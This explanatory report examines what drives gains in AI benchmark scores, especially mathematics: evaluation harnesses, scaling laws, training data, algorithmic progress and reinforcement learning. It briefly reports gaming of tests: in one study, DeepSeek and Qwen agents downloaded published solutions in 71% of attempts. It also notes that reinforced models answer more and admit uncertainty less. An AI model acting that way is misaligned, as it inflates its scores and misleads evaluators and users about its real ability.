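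The harness made little difference in MathArena's checks. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.4% in Google's harness and 41.5% and 42.7% in two others. A DeepSeek model scored 45.3% in three harnesses, including DeepSeek's own, and 48.1% in a fourth. These gaps are small enough to be chance, but each test had fewer than 60 questions, so the checks could also have missed a real difference of several points.

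This comparison does not show how much the tools helped, because every harness had them. In another MathArena experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 84% without tools on 65 questions that GPT-6.1 Sol had written from September's papers. With tools, they scored 92% and 82% on the official September questions. Tools may therefore have added little for these two models, but nobody had reviewed the 65 questions, which may have been easier than the official ones.

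Other studies have found larger differences between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on 274 general tasks. The best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for each of nine models, and by 39.2 points for a Qwen model.

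Some of these gaps would appear even if all the harnesses were equally good, because chance alone would separate the best of seven scores from the worst. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and reran models with nothing changed to measure the effect of chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently the best.

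*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also found that three models ranked in the same order under three harness settings, and that the settings mainly affected how consistent the models' results were from run to run. But the harness can have a large effect on particular models. Liu and Han link a loss of 8 to 9 points for one Qwen model to a harness that did not continue replies that had reached the length limit.

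Internet access can matter much more than the harness. Liu and Han allowed it in their early runs, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked access.

### Telling a changed test from a changed model

An evaluator can separate the effect of a better model from the effect of changed testing conditions by running the old and new models under both sets of conditions. In an example with invented numbers, an old model scored 31% on its release and a new model scores 63% a year later, but the testers have also rewritten the prompt and raised the limit on tool calls. The evaluator then runs the old model under the new conditions and the new model under the old ones, using the same questions.

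| | Old conditions | New conditions | Gain from new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 31% | 48% | 17 points |
| New model | 44% | 63% | 19 points |
| Gain from new model | 13 points | 15 points | |

The published scores rose by 32 points, but only 13 to 15 of those points came from the new model. If the old model had scored 61% under the new test conditions, almost the whole rise would have come from the change in conditions.

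The new conditions seem to raise the new model's score slightly more than the old model's, by 19 points rather than 17, but this could be chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points and each score is an average of ten runs, each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. The standard error is 2.2 points for the gain from one score to another and 3.2 points for the difference between two gains. The evaluator would need many more runs to tell whether the 2-point difference is real.

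Liu and Han give a real table of this kind, covering two models and two harnesses on the 447 easier tasks. The DeepSeek scores are averages of two runs.

| | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.6% | 83.4% |

DeepSeek leads by more than 13 points in OpenCode but by only about 5 in Claude Code. Someone who saw only the OpenCode scores would greatly overestimate its lead in Claude Code.

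The method requires the old model and a full record of the old conditions, but companies often withdraw old models. It also cannot detect whether the new model saw the questions in training, because that exposure may inflate its score under both sets of conditions.

MathArena's August 2026 update shows why evaluators should keep old models and settings. It introduced tools, harder questions and a new grader for ArXivMath at once. The new grader's verdicts almost always matched the correct labels on old replies, so the grader is unlikely to have changed scores much. The researchers could measure the effect of the tools by giving some older models the old questions again, with and without tools.

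## Larger models and more mathematical training text

Until about the end of 2024, developers improved their models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more and better text. They usually changed model size, the amount of text and its quality at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### How loss falls as computation grows

A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as developers spend more computation on pretraining. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Rosenfeld and colleagues discovered the pattern, and Kaplan and colleagues gave it its name in 2020. A simple form is

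L = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training computation. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate A and α from a series of training runs. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so developers can raise C by using a larger model, more text or both.

The exponent α is small, so each further improvement takes far more computation than the last. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a value of 0.093 for small modern models. At that value, ten times as much computation removes about 19% of the loss above E, and removing half of that loss takes about 1,700 times as much computation. A 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, which used different text and divided it into tokens differently, found an exponent of 0.154. At that value, removing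 half takes about 90 times as much.

The simple form assumes that developers sensibly balance model size and the amount of training text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes training runs by whether computation, text or model size is the main limit. For example, if a model is too small to learn much more, doubling its training text will improve it little.

A good forecast of loss may still give a poor forecast of accuracy on a task. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and mathematics may be a tiny part of it. Suppose 1% of the tokens are mathematical, and a change in training cuts the loss on them from 1.5 to 1.0. The average loss falls by only 0.005, although the model may now solve many more problems. Exact-match scoring and loss thresholds can make the relationship between loss and accuracy even less regular.

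*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found that task scores, suitably transformed, closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss did correspond to ability, even across different model designs, as long as the training text stayed the same. However, developers have kept changing the training text, especially for mathematics.

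### Size, text and voting in Minerva

Minerva, the Google model that beat the 2022 forecasts for MATH, is an unusually clear example of the effect of mathematical training text. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) further trained three sizes of PaLM, a general language model, on technical text. They collected 17.5 billion tokens from web pages containing formulas and 21 billion from research papers, and kept the formulas intact when they cleaned the pages. General text made up 5% of the mixture.

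The table gives scores on MATH. PaLM and Minerva each made one attempt per problem, except in the last column, where Minerva gave the most common of many answers.

| Parameters | Tokens of further training | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 164 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

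For the largest PaLM model, further training added 24.8 points and voting over 64 solutions added another 16.7. Without further training, PaLM's score rose by only 7.3 points from the smallest version to the largest, and the smallest Minerva scored higher than the largest PaLM.

Further training added computation as well as mathematical text. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train another copy of PaLM on 26 billion more tokens of ordinary text. That copy would probably improve only slightly, because increasing PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters raised its score by 4.4 points and added much more computation than the further training did.

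The Minerva models also differed in how much they were trained, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size. The smallest was trained on enough tokens to cover the technical text about four times, while the largest was trained on only enough to cover about two-thirds of it once. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the largest model highly undertrained, so its 6-point lead over the middle one probably understates the benefit of size.

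A larger model made fewer mistakes of several kinds. Lewkowycz and colleagues compared the two smaller Minerva models, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, on 216 problems that only one of them solved and on which both gave a clear majority answer. The larger of the two solved 201. On those 201, the smaller one reasoned incorrectly in 82 cases and miscalculated in 70.

Minerva also seems to have learned from mathematical text much of what it would have learned from training on contest problems. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems significantly improved PaLM but not Minerva. The researchers found little evidence that Minerva had memorised test solutions.

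### Why "size or text?" has no single answer

The score rose by 32.1 points from the smallest PaLM to the largest Minerva. Increasing the model's size first adds 7.3 points, and the mathematical training text then adds 24.8. In the reverse order, the text adds 12.6 points and size adds 19.5. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 13.4 points for size and 18.7 for the text. The text's share includes the effect of the extra computation.

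In these figures, which are in points, size and text seem to strengthen each other, but in odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) they seem to weaken each other's effect. Greater size multiplies the odds by 6.3 without the technical text and by only 3.1 with it. The largest model's further training was shorter, which may explain part of the difference. Even with equal training, though, points and odds could lead to different conclusions about whether two causes reinforce each other.

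Algorithms and computation also interact. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows this for the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the type behind modern language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Developers would have gained much less from the switch if they had never increased computation.

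*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to give an extreme example of how gains from better algorithms can depend on training computation. Capability equals A·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation, until A reaches T. Raising A further adds nothing, and capability stays at T². If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 20 leaves capability at 100. Then doubling T raises it to 400, compared with 200 if A had stayed at 10. Someone who made the changes in that order would credit the whole gain to computation, although half of the final capability depends on the better algorithms.

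The measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of transformers that use only part of the network for each token. As developers train them with more computation, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. They stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

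### Estimates of computation, algorithms and data

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training computation models need each year to reach the same ability. Most estimates count better training text as part of this progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models, that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. This is a 2.7-fold reduction each year (95% interval about 1.8 to 6.3).

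Ho and colleagues made a higher estimate with their combined scale for benchmarks. They assumed that a model's ability is

k·ln F + b

where F is its training computation and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three Llama families, since each family used one training method. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

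The estimate is very sensitive to k. Two of the Llama families give fourfold and fivefold yearly reductions, while the third gives a twentyfold reduction, and the overall range is 1 to 50. By the central estimate, better algorithms and data account for about half of the yearly rise in ability, but the range is consistent with anything from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates the yearly reduction at about tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimate is a researcher's judgement based on several studies, not a separate measurement.

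Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give computation a much larger role. They collected scores for 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and used a regression to separate the effects of computation, release period and developer. Its outcome variable was the log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the score adjusted for guessing. The table breaks down the gain from Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, to GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%.

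| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training computation | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between the two developers | +0.3 |
| Everything else about the two models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Computation accounts for more than the whole gain because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size and developer. The regression is less precise than the table suggests. Its published standard error gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 4.3 for the contribution of computation.

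The choice of starting model also matters. Llama 2 70B was the best early model in the data, but GPT-4 came out four months earlier. The regression uses an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training computation, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, or 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B used. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which would mean GPT-4.5 used only about 190 times as much computation as GPT-4.

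Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose computation figures came from that outside source. Computation was still the largest contributor, but the published contributions add up to 1.2, while the scores imply a gain of 1.8. This check therefore gives only limited support to the main result.

Mertens and colleagues found that computation accounted for 73% to 75% of the best models' performance on the hardest level of MATH. Shared progress in algorithms and data had the same effect as an 11-fold increase in computation, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. They suggest that some developers had concentrated on mathematics. They left reasoning models out of the main analysis, so their results provide little evidence about the jump from GPT-4o to o1.

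### Separating the text from the model

Most of these studies cannot separate the effect of better text from that of better model design. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better text had a far larger effect than most changes to the models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models from scratch. They chose one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of the two, and evaluated them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

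Better text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better designs and training settings reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The yearly factors are 1.51 for text (one-standard-deviation interval 1.45 to 1.57) and 1.24 for designs and settings (1.19 to 1.29). Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty in the second factor to be wider, because they could tune only a few settings.

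The researchers describe the effects of model design and training text as mostly independent, since the sum of the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But if the savings in computation were independent, the best design and text together would cut computation about 44-fold. The combined improvement they measured, 1.57-fold a year, amounts to only about 15-fold, so the savings from design and text seem to overlap considerably.

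The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about two million times fewer than the estimate for GPT-4. Patel and Han point out that careful filtering may matter less for larger models, which can learn more from lower-quality text. Many design improvements are also meant to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that would not appear in small runs. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in English, so the result may not hold for competition mathematics.

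### Synthetic mathematics and small models

Collections of mathematical text have grown since Minerva's, which had 38.5 billion tokens. *MegaMath* (2025) describes an open collection of 371 billion tokens, and *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes one of more than 1.8 trillion, made for the Ling 2.0 models. Both collections include synthetic text, which language models write or rewrite.

Developers can produce synthetic mathematics in several ways. Ling 2.0's developers generated questions with step-by-step solutions, as well as new problems from a network of thousands of mathematical concepts. The collection behind *Limite 1B* (2026), a small model trained mainly on mathematics, includes synthetic textbooks, lecture notes and conversations between teachers and students. About 40% of the collection's web text is rewritten pages. In *Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models*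 (2025), researchers added 30.5 billion tokens of synthetic text to 7.2 billion tokens of problems and solutions.

The published gains vary. For *More Data or Better Data?* (2025), researchers rewrote mathematics books in a more educational style. Training on the resulting 760 million tokens raised a model's score on MATH by 1.72 points, but the researchers warn that simply collecting more text does not always help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that selected web pages, altered versions of those pages and synthetic solutions all improved scores on mathematics benchmarks.

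Small models trained on better text can beat much larger, older ones. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored much higher on MMLU than GPT-3, with about a ninth as many parameters and about the same training computation. Mertens and colleagues found that the computation needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell about 50-fold among major developers in just over two years.

But a small model can still take a lot of computation to train. The Ling developers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on more than 1.8 trillion tokens of mathematics, and it beat two Qwen models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, the training took about 1.1 × 10²² operations, more than the further training of the 8-billion-parameter Minerva.

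Part of a small model's ability may also come from a larger one. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger model's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of an earlier language model, BERT, with about 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train BERT itself. Similarly, if a large model writes the solutions that a small one learns from, some of the gain that seems to come from better data comes from computation used on the large model.

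By 2025, more pretraining no longer guaranteed the best results. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page says GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored much higher on Ho and colleagues' ability scale, at 2.65 compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5.

### Model size and writing quality

Larger models often write better, but the improvement is uneven. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) compares versions of OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's story endings scored 19% higher for quality. On a poetry task, it scored 1.5% lower for quality but 20% higher for originality, which was measured by how many short word sequences were absent from the training text.

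*LLM Review* (2026) reports that model judges gave larger models higher marks for creative writing, while automatic measures of novelty stayed fairly stable. The higher marks may partly reflect the judges' preference for certain styles.

Longer stories require other skills. In *When Stories Evolve*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on interactive stories in which a player's choices affected what happened next. The models included five versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Larger versions were better at continuing a story for the planned number of steps, but not reliably better at avoiding contradictions or developing the plot. Language models graded the stories, and on a sample of 120, their judgments about contradictions matched human labels about 86% of the time.

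For essays, the closest evidence comes from studies of political persuasion, which measure changes in readers' opinions, not writing quality. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a tenfold increase in scale was associated with a gain in persuasion of 1.59 percentage points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Differences in post-training could easily outweigh that gain.

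OpenAI built GPT-4.5 mainly by scaling up pretraining. *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5's replies to GPT-4o's between 56.8% and 63.2% of the time, depending on the type of query, which is a lead of about 50 to 90 Elo points. The queries were not all writing tasks, and OpenAI had also changed its training methods, so size may explain only part of the lead. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, fine-tuning a model on authors' books had a much larger effect without changing the model's size.

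## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Competition mathematics scores rose most steeply with OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and their successors. On Epoch AI's index, the best reasoning models have improved more than twice as fast as the best earlier models did. OpenAI and DeepSeek trained these models with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its method when it released R1 in January 2025.

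### How a checked answer changes the model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs questions with known answers, but no worked solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek used it to train an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a question.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A separate reward encourages the model to keep its working apart from its answer.
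3. The training algorithm compares each solution's reward with those of the other solutions to the same question. The result is called the solution's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. The updated model moves on to new questions.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates with 32 questions each, so it learned from about 5.3 million of its own solutions.

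The advantage of solution i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the solutions to that question. Suppose a model makes four attempts to count the positive integers below 1000 that are multiples of 7 but not of 5. It answers 142, 114, 142 and 170. The first and third attempts forgot to exclude the multiples of 5, and the last added them instead of subtracting. Only 114 is right, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

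| Correct solutions out of four | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | |

A rare success therefore gets a strong push, while a question that the model always or never solves teaches it nothing.

The algorithm assigns the same advantage to every step of a solution. If a bad argument happens to end in the correct answer, all of its steps become more likely, while a good argument with a slip in the last line becomes less likely. The reward doesn't depend directly on whether the argument is valid, but over many samples sound steps usually become more likely because they appear more often in solutions that end correctly.

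### First results from o1 and R1-Zero

With one attempt per problem, o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 45% for o1-preview, an early version, and 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also reported a score of 93% when a trained scoring program chose among 1,000 of o1's answers to each problem.

R1-Zero's score on the same problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, according to the original figures quoted in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). A later version of DeepSeek's paper reports a final score of 77.9%. With voting, R1-Zero reached 86.7%. Guo and colleagues estimate that this training cost about $202,000 in rented computing, excluding pretraining of the underlying model.

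Measuring from the starting score of 15.6% exaggerates what reinforcement learning added, because that score belongs to a model that had only been pretrained. DeepSeek-V3, which the company built from the same pretrained model with more conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero gained 62 points during its own training and finished about 39 points ahead of V3.

Prior exposure to the questions is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which had several further stages of training, solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, a contest held after its training, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-V3.

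Alternatively, the pretrained model may have already learned to reason at length from other companies' models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its training text included many web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. They therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary version trained to follow instructions. The method can evidently work without examples from reasoning models.

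Reinforcement learning needs a capable starting model. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on the AIME, and their replies became repetitive as they grew longer. Qwen2-Math-7B was no larger, but its developers had specialised it in mathematics. A jump in scores after reinforcement learning is therefore partly due to pretraining.

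R1-Zero's replies grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not directly depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. On the hardest level of MATH, the model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

Some of this change was abrupt, though the learning behind it may have been more gradual. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a reply to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average length jumped. The word "wait" also became much more common after about 8,000 updates. The higher limit may have contributed to this increase, although DeepSeek presents it as an "aha moment".

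### Training and inference compute

A reasoning model differs from an older model in its training and in how much it writes per question. Giving the older model more computation is one way to separate the effects of these differences. The table shows scores on the 2024 AIME, using the slightly lower GPT-4o figure from the appendix to OpenAI's announcement.

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 64 answers | Gain from voting |
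|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 points |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 points |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 6.9 points |

Even with 64 attempts per problem, GPT-4o remained 61 points behind a single attempt by o1.

Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison on 366 problems from contests held in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8% of them, using an average of 8,793 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers to each problem used more tokens in total than R1 did, but hardly raised GPT-4o's score.

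Voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote over enough attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer. Longer reasoning can do better because the model can notice an error and try another method, while separate attempts cannot build on one another.

These comparisons show that GPT-4o could not have matched the new models simply by producing more text, but they don't show that inference compute was unimportant. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, so it would probably fail many problems it can solve if it had to stop after 711. Much of the training's value comes from teaching the model to use long reasoning well, so the effects of training and inference compute cannot be fully separated.

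OpenAI's charts for o1 show AIME accuracy rising smoothly with the logarithm of computation, both during training and while answering. If the relationship is a straight line,

accuracy = a + b·log₁₀ C

where C is the computation and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. If b is 10 points, going from 50% to 80% takes 1,000 times as much computation. The line must eventually flatten, since no score can exceed 100%.

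The o1 model scored 74% with one answer, 83% when voting chose among 64 answers, and 93% when the scoring program chose among 1,000. Some of the last 10 points may have come from better selection rather than more answers, so the three scores may not belong on such a line.

### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or makes them reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt,

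pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain none, so pass@2 is 50%.

Training can raise a model's test score when it gets one attempt per problem but lower its score when it gets many. Suppose a test has two problems, and the original model solves one 20% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

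| Attempts | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with a few attempts at each problem, but worse with tens or hundreds. This held across several families of models and in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before training and 19 afterwards, all 19 of them among the original 23.

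They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 contest problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Updates | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After the first 150 updates, the model gained another 16 points on its training problems but only 3 on new ones, so the later updates mostly taught it the training problems themselves. More varied training problems might have reduced the decline in the last column.

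One objection to large values of k is that more attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. To address this, Yue and colleagues removed problems that the model could guess without working, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The original model had solved seven of these, at least five of them with a valid solution. The trained model had valid solutions to four of the six it had solved. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests. Guessing therefore does not explain the result, although they read only a small sample of solutions.

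The dispute depends partly on what counts as an ability. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, someone without the answer key cannot tell which attempt is right, and choosing the most common answer will not find it. Raising that success rate to 90% is a large practical gain, even if the model could already solve the problem occasionally. Rare successes are more useful when a program can recognise a correct answer. A version of o1 trained for programming earned 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, and 362 with 10,000.

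Yue and colleagues also tested only models with at most 32 billion parameters. Their own training run had 450 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they leave open whether much more training would change the outcome. Their finding is good evidence about small models and short training runs, but it doesn't show whether a 2026 model before reinforcement learning would solve the same olympiad problems given enough attempts.

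### Longer training and harder questions

Some longer training runs seem to have extended what a model could solve. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 study in which Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer, limited how far it could drift from a reference copy, and periodically reset that copy. Liu and colleagues reported that the trained model produced solutions that sampling from the original did not, and that it improved most on tasks where the original had done badly.

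The measured gains from reinforcement learning also depend on the metric. Tu and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues that counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. This metric often shows larger gains than pass@k does, which would be expected if the original models reach some right answers by bad arguments. But Tu and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Wu and colleagues in which training tends to remove more possible solutions than it adds.

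The advantage formula may explain why short runs add little. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every sampled solution fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 solutions will contain a success only 1.6% of the time. When a success occurs, its advantage is 3.9, so the model could eventually learn from it in a long run that returns to the problem many times. Practice on easier problems may also raise the success rate on harder ones.

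Cai and colleagues tried to overcome this obstacle with a small amount of help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they gave the model being trained 256 attempts at every training problem, chose 20 problems at or just beyond its limit, and trained it on the teacher's solutions to them. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

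Results varied widely around that average of −0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for a Llama model, so it does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

Some of the original models also appear not to have been tested at their best. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each and 16.7% with 256. Random guessing would solve about 23% with 256 attempts, and an older model of similar size and origin had scored 55.5% with one attempt in DeepSeek's tests. The replies may have been cut short or failed to give an answer in the required form. If so, some of the gains could come from learning to finish an answer.

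Even if the gains are real, they fit Yue and colleagues' account fairly well, because Cai and colleagues' method includes some distillation. Yue and colleagues had found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning alone, raised a model's score at every number of attempts. Guo and colleagues saw a similar advantage for distillation on one attempt. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after imitating R1's solutions. But distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it can't explain how the best model of its time improved.

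Another approach is to have the model make its own practice harder. In *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote misleading hints for problems and also tried to solve the problems despite them. The reward for a hint was the fall in the success rate, so a hint that lowered it from 80% to 50% earned 0.3. Average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 7 to 10 points for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Hints from the smallest model also lowered the accuracy of leading GPT and Gemini models by 4 to 5 points. The method seems to make models less easily distracted, which is closer to greater reliability than to new mathematical ability.

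Some Qwen models have improved at mathematics after reinforcement learning with random rewards, so a gain after reinforcement learning does not prove that the reward taught the model any mathematics.

### Training models to write proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. The 26,000 mathematics questions used in training all had a number, expression or equation as the answer. This helps explain why reasoning models of early 2025 did so much better on the AIME than on the USAMO, which requires proofs.

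Formal languages such as Lean offer one solution, because a program can check every step and the reward can again be 1 or 0. A 2025 study of theorem proving by He and colleagues, cited by Tu and colleagues, found that DeepSeek's algorithm tends to reinforce solutions the model was already likely to produce. Adding a bonus for correct but unlikely proofs increased the number of theorems the model could prove when given several attempts. This change to the reward seems to have widened what the model could do, and rare successes are useful here because the checker can identify them.

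For proofs in ordinary language, developers need a person or a model judge to assign the reward. A lenient judge, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was when marking the 2026 USAMO, does more harm in training than in testing, because each false proof it rewards makes the model being trained more likely to write similar ones.

A reward of 1 or 0 also does not reward a model for admitting that it is stuck, because "I don't know" scores the same zero as a wrong answer. Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 of a set of factual questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both models attempted, but its accuracy on those that only R1 attempted was modest. Smaller models trained only to imitate R1's solutions showed a similar fall in unanswered questions, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause.

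Changing the reward could reduce this problem. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0.2 for admitting failure and 0 for a wrong answer. Its expected reward is then highest if it answers only when its chance of being right is above 20%. BrokenArXiv already uses similar partial credit in testing.

### Rewards for fiction and essays

No program can check whether a story is good, so developers cannot apply the same method directly. A program can check some properties of a text, such as its length or whether it includes a required character. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in the requested language. This made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. A rubric can combine many such checks, but a dull story may pass all of them, and qualities such as originality still need a judge.

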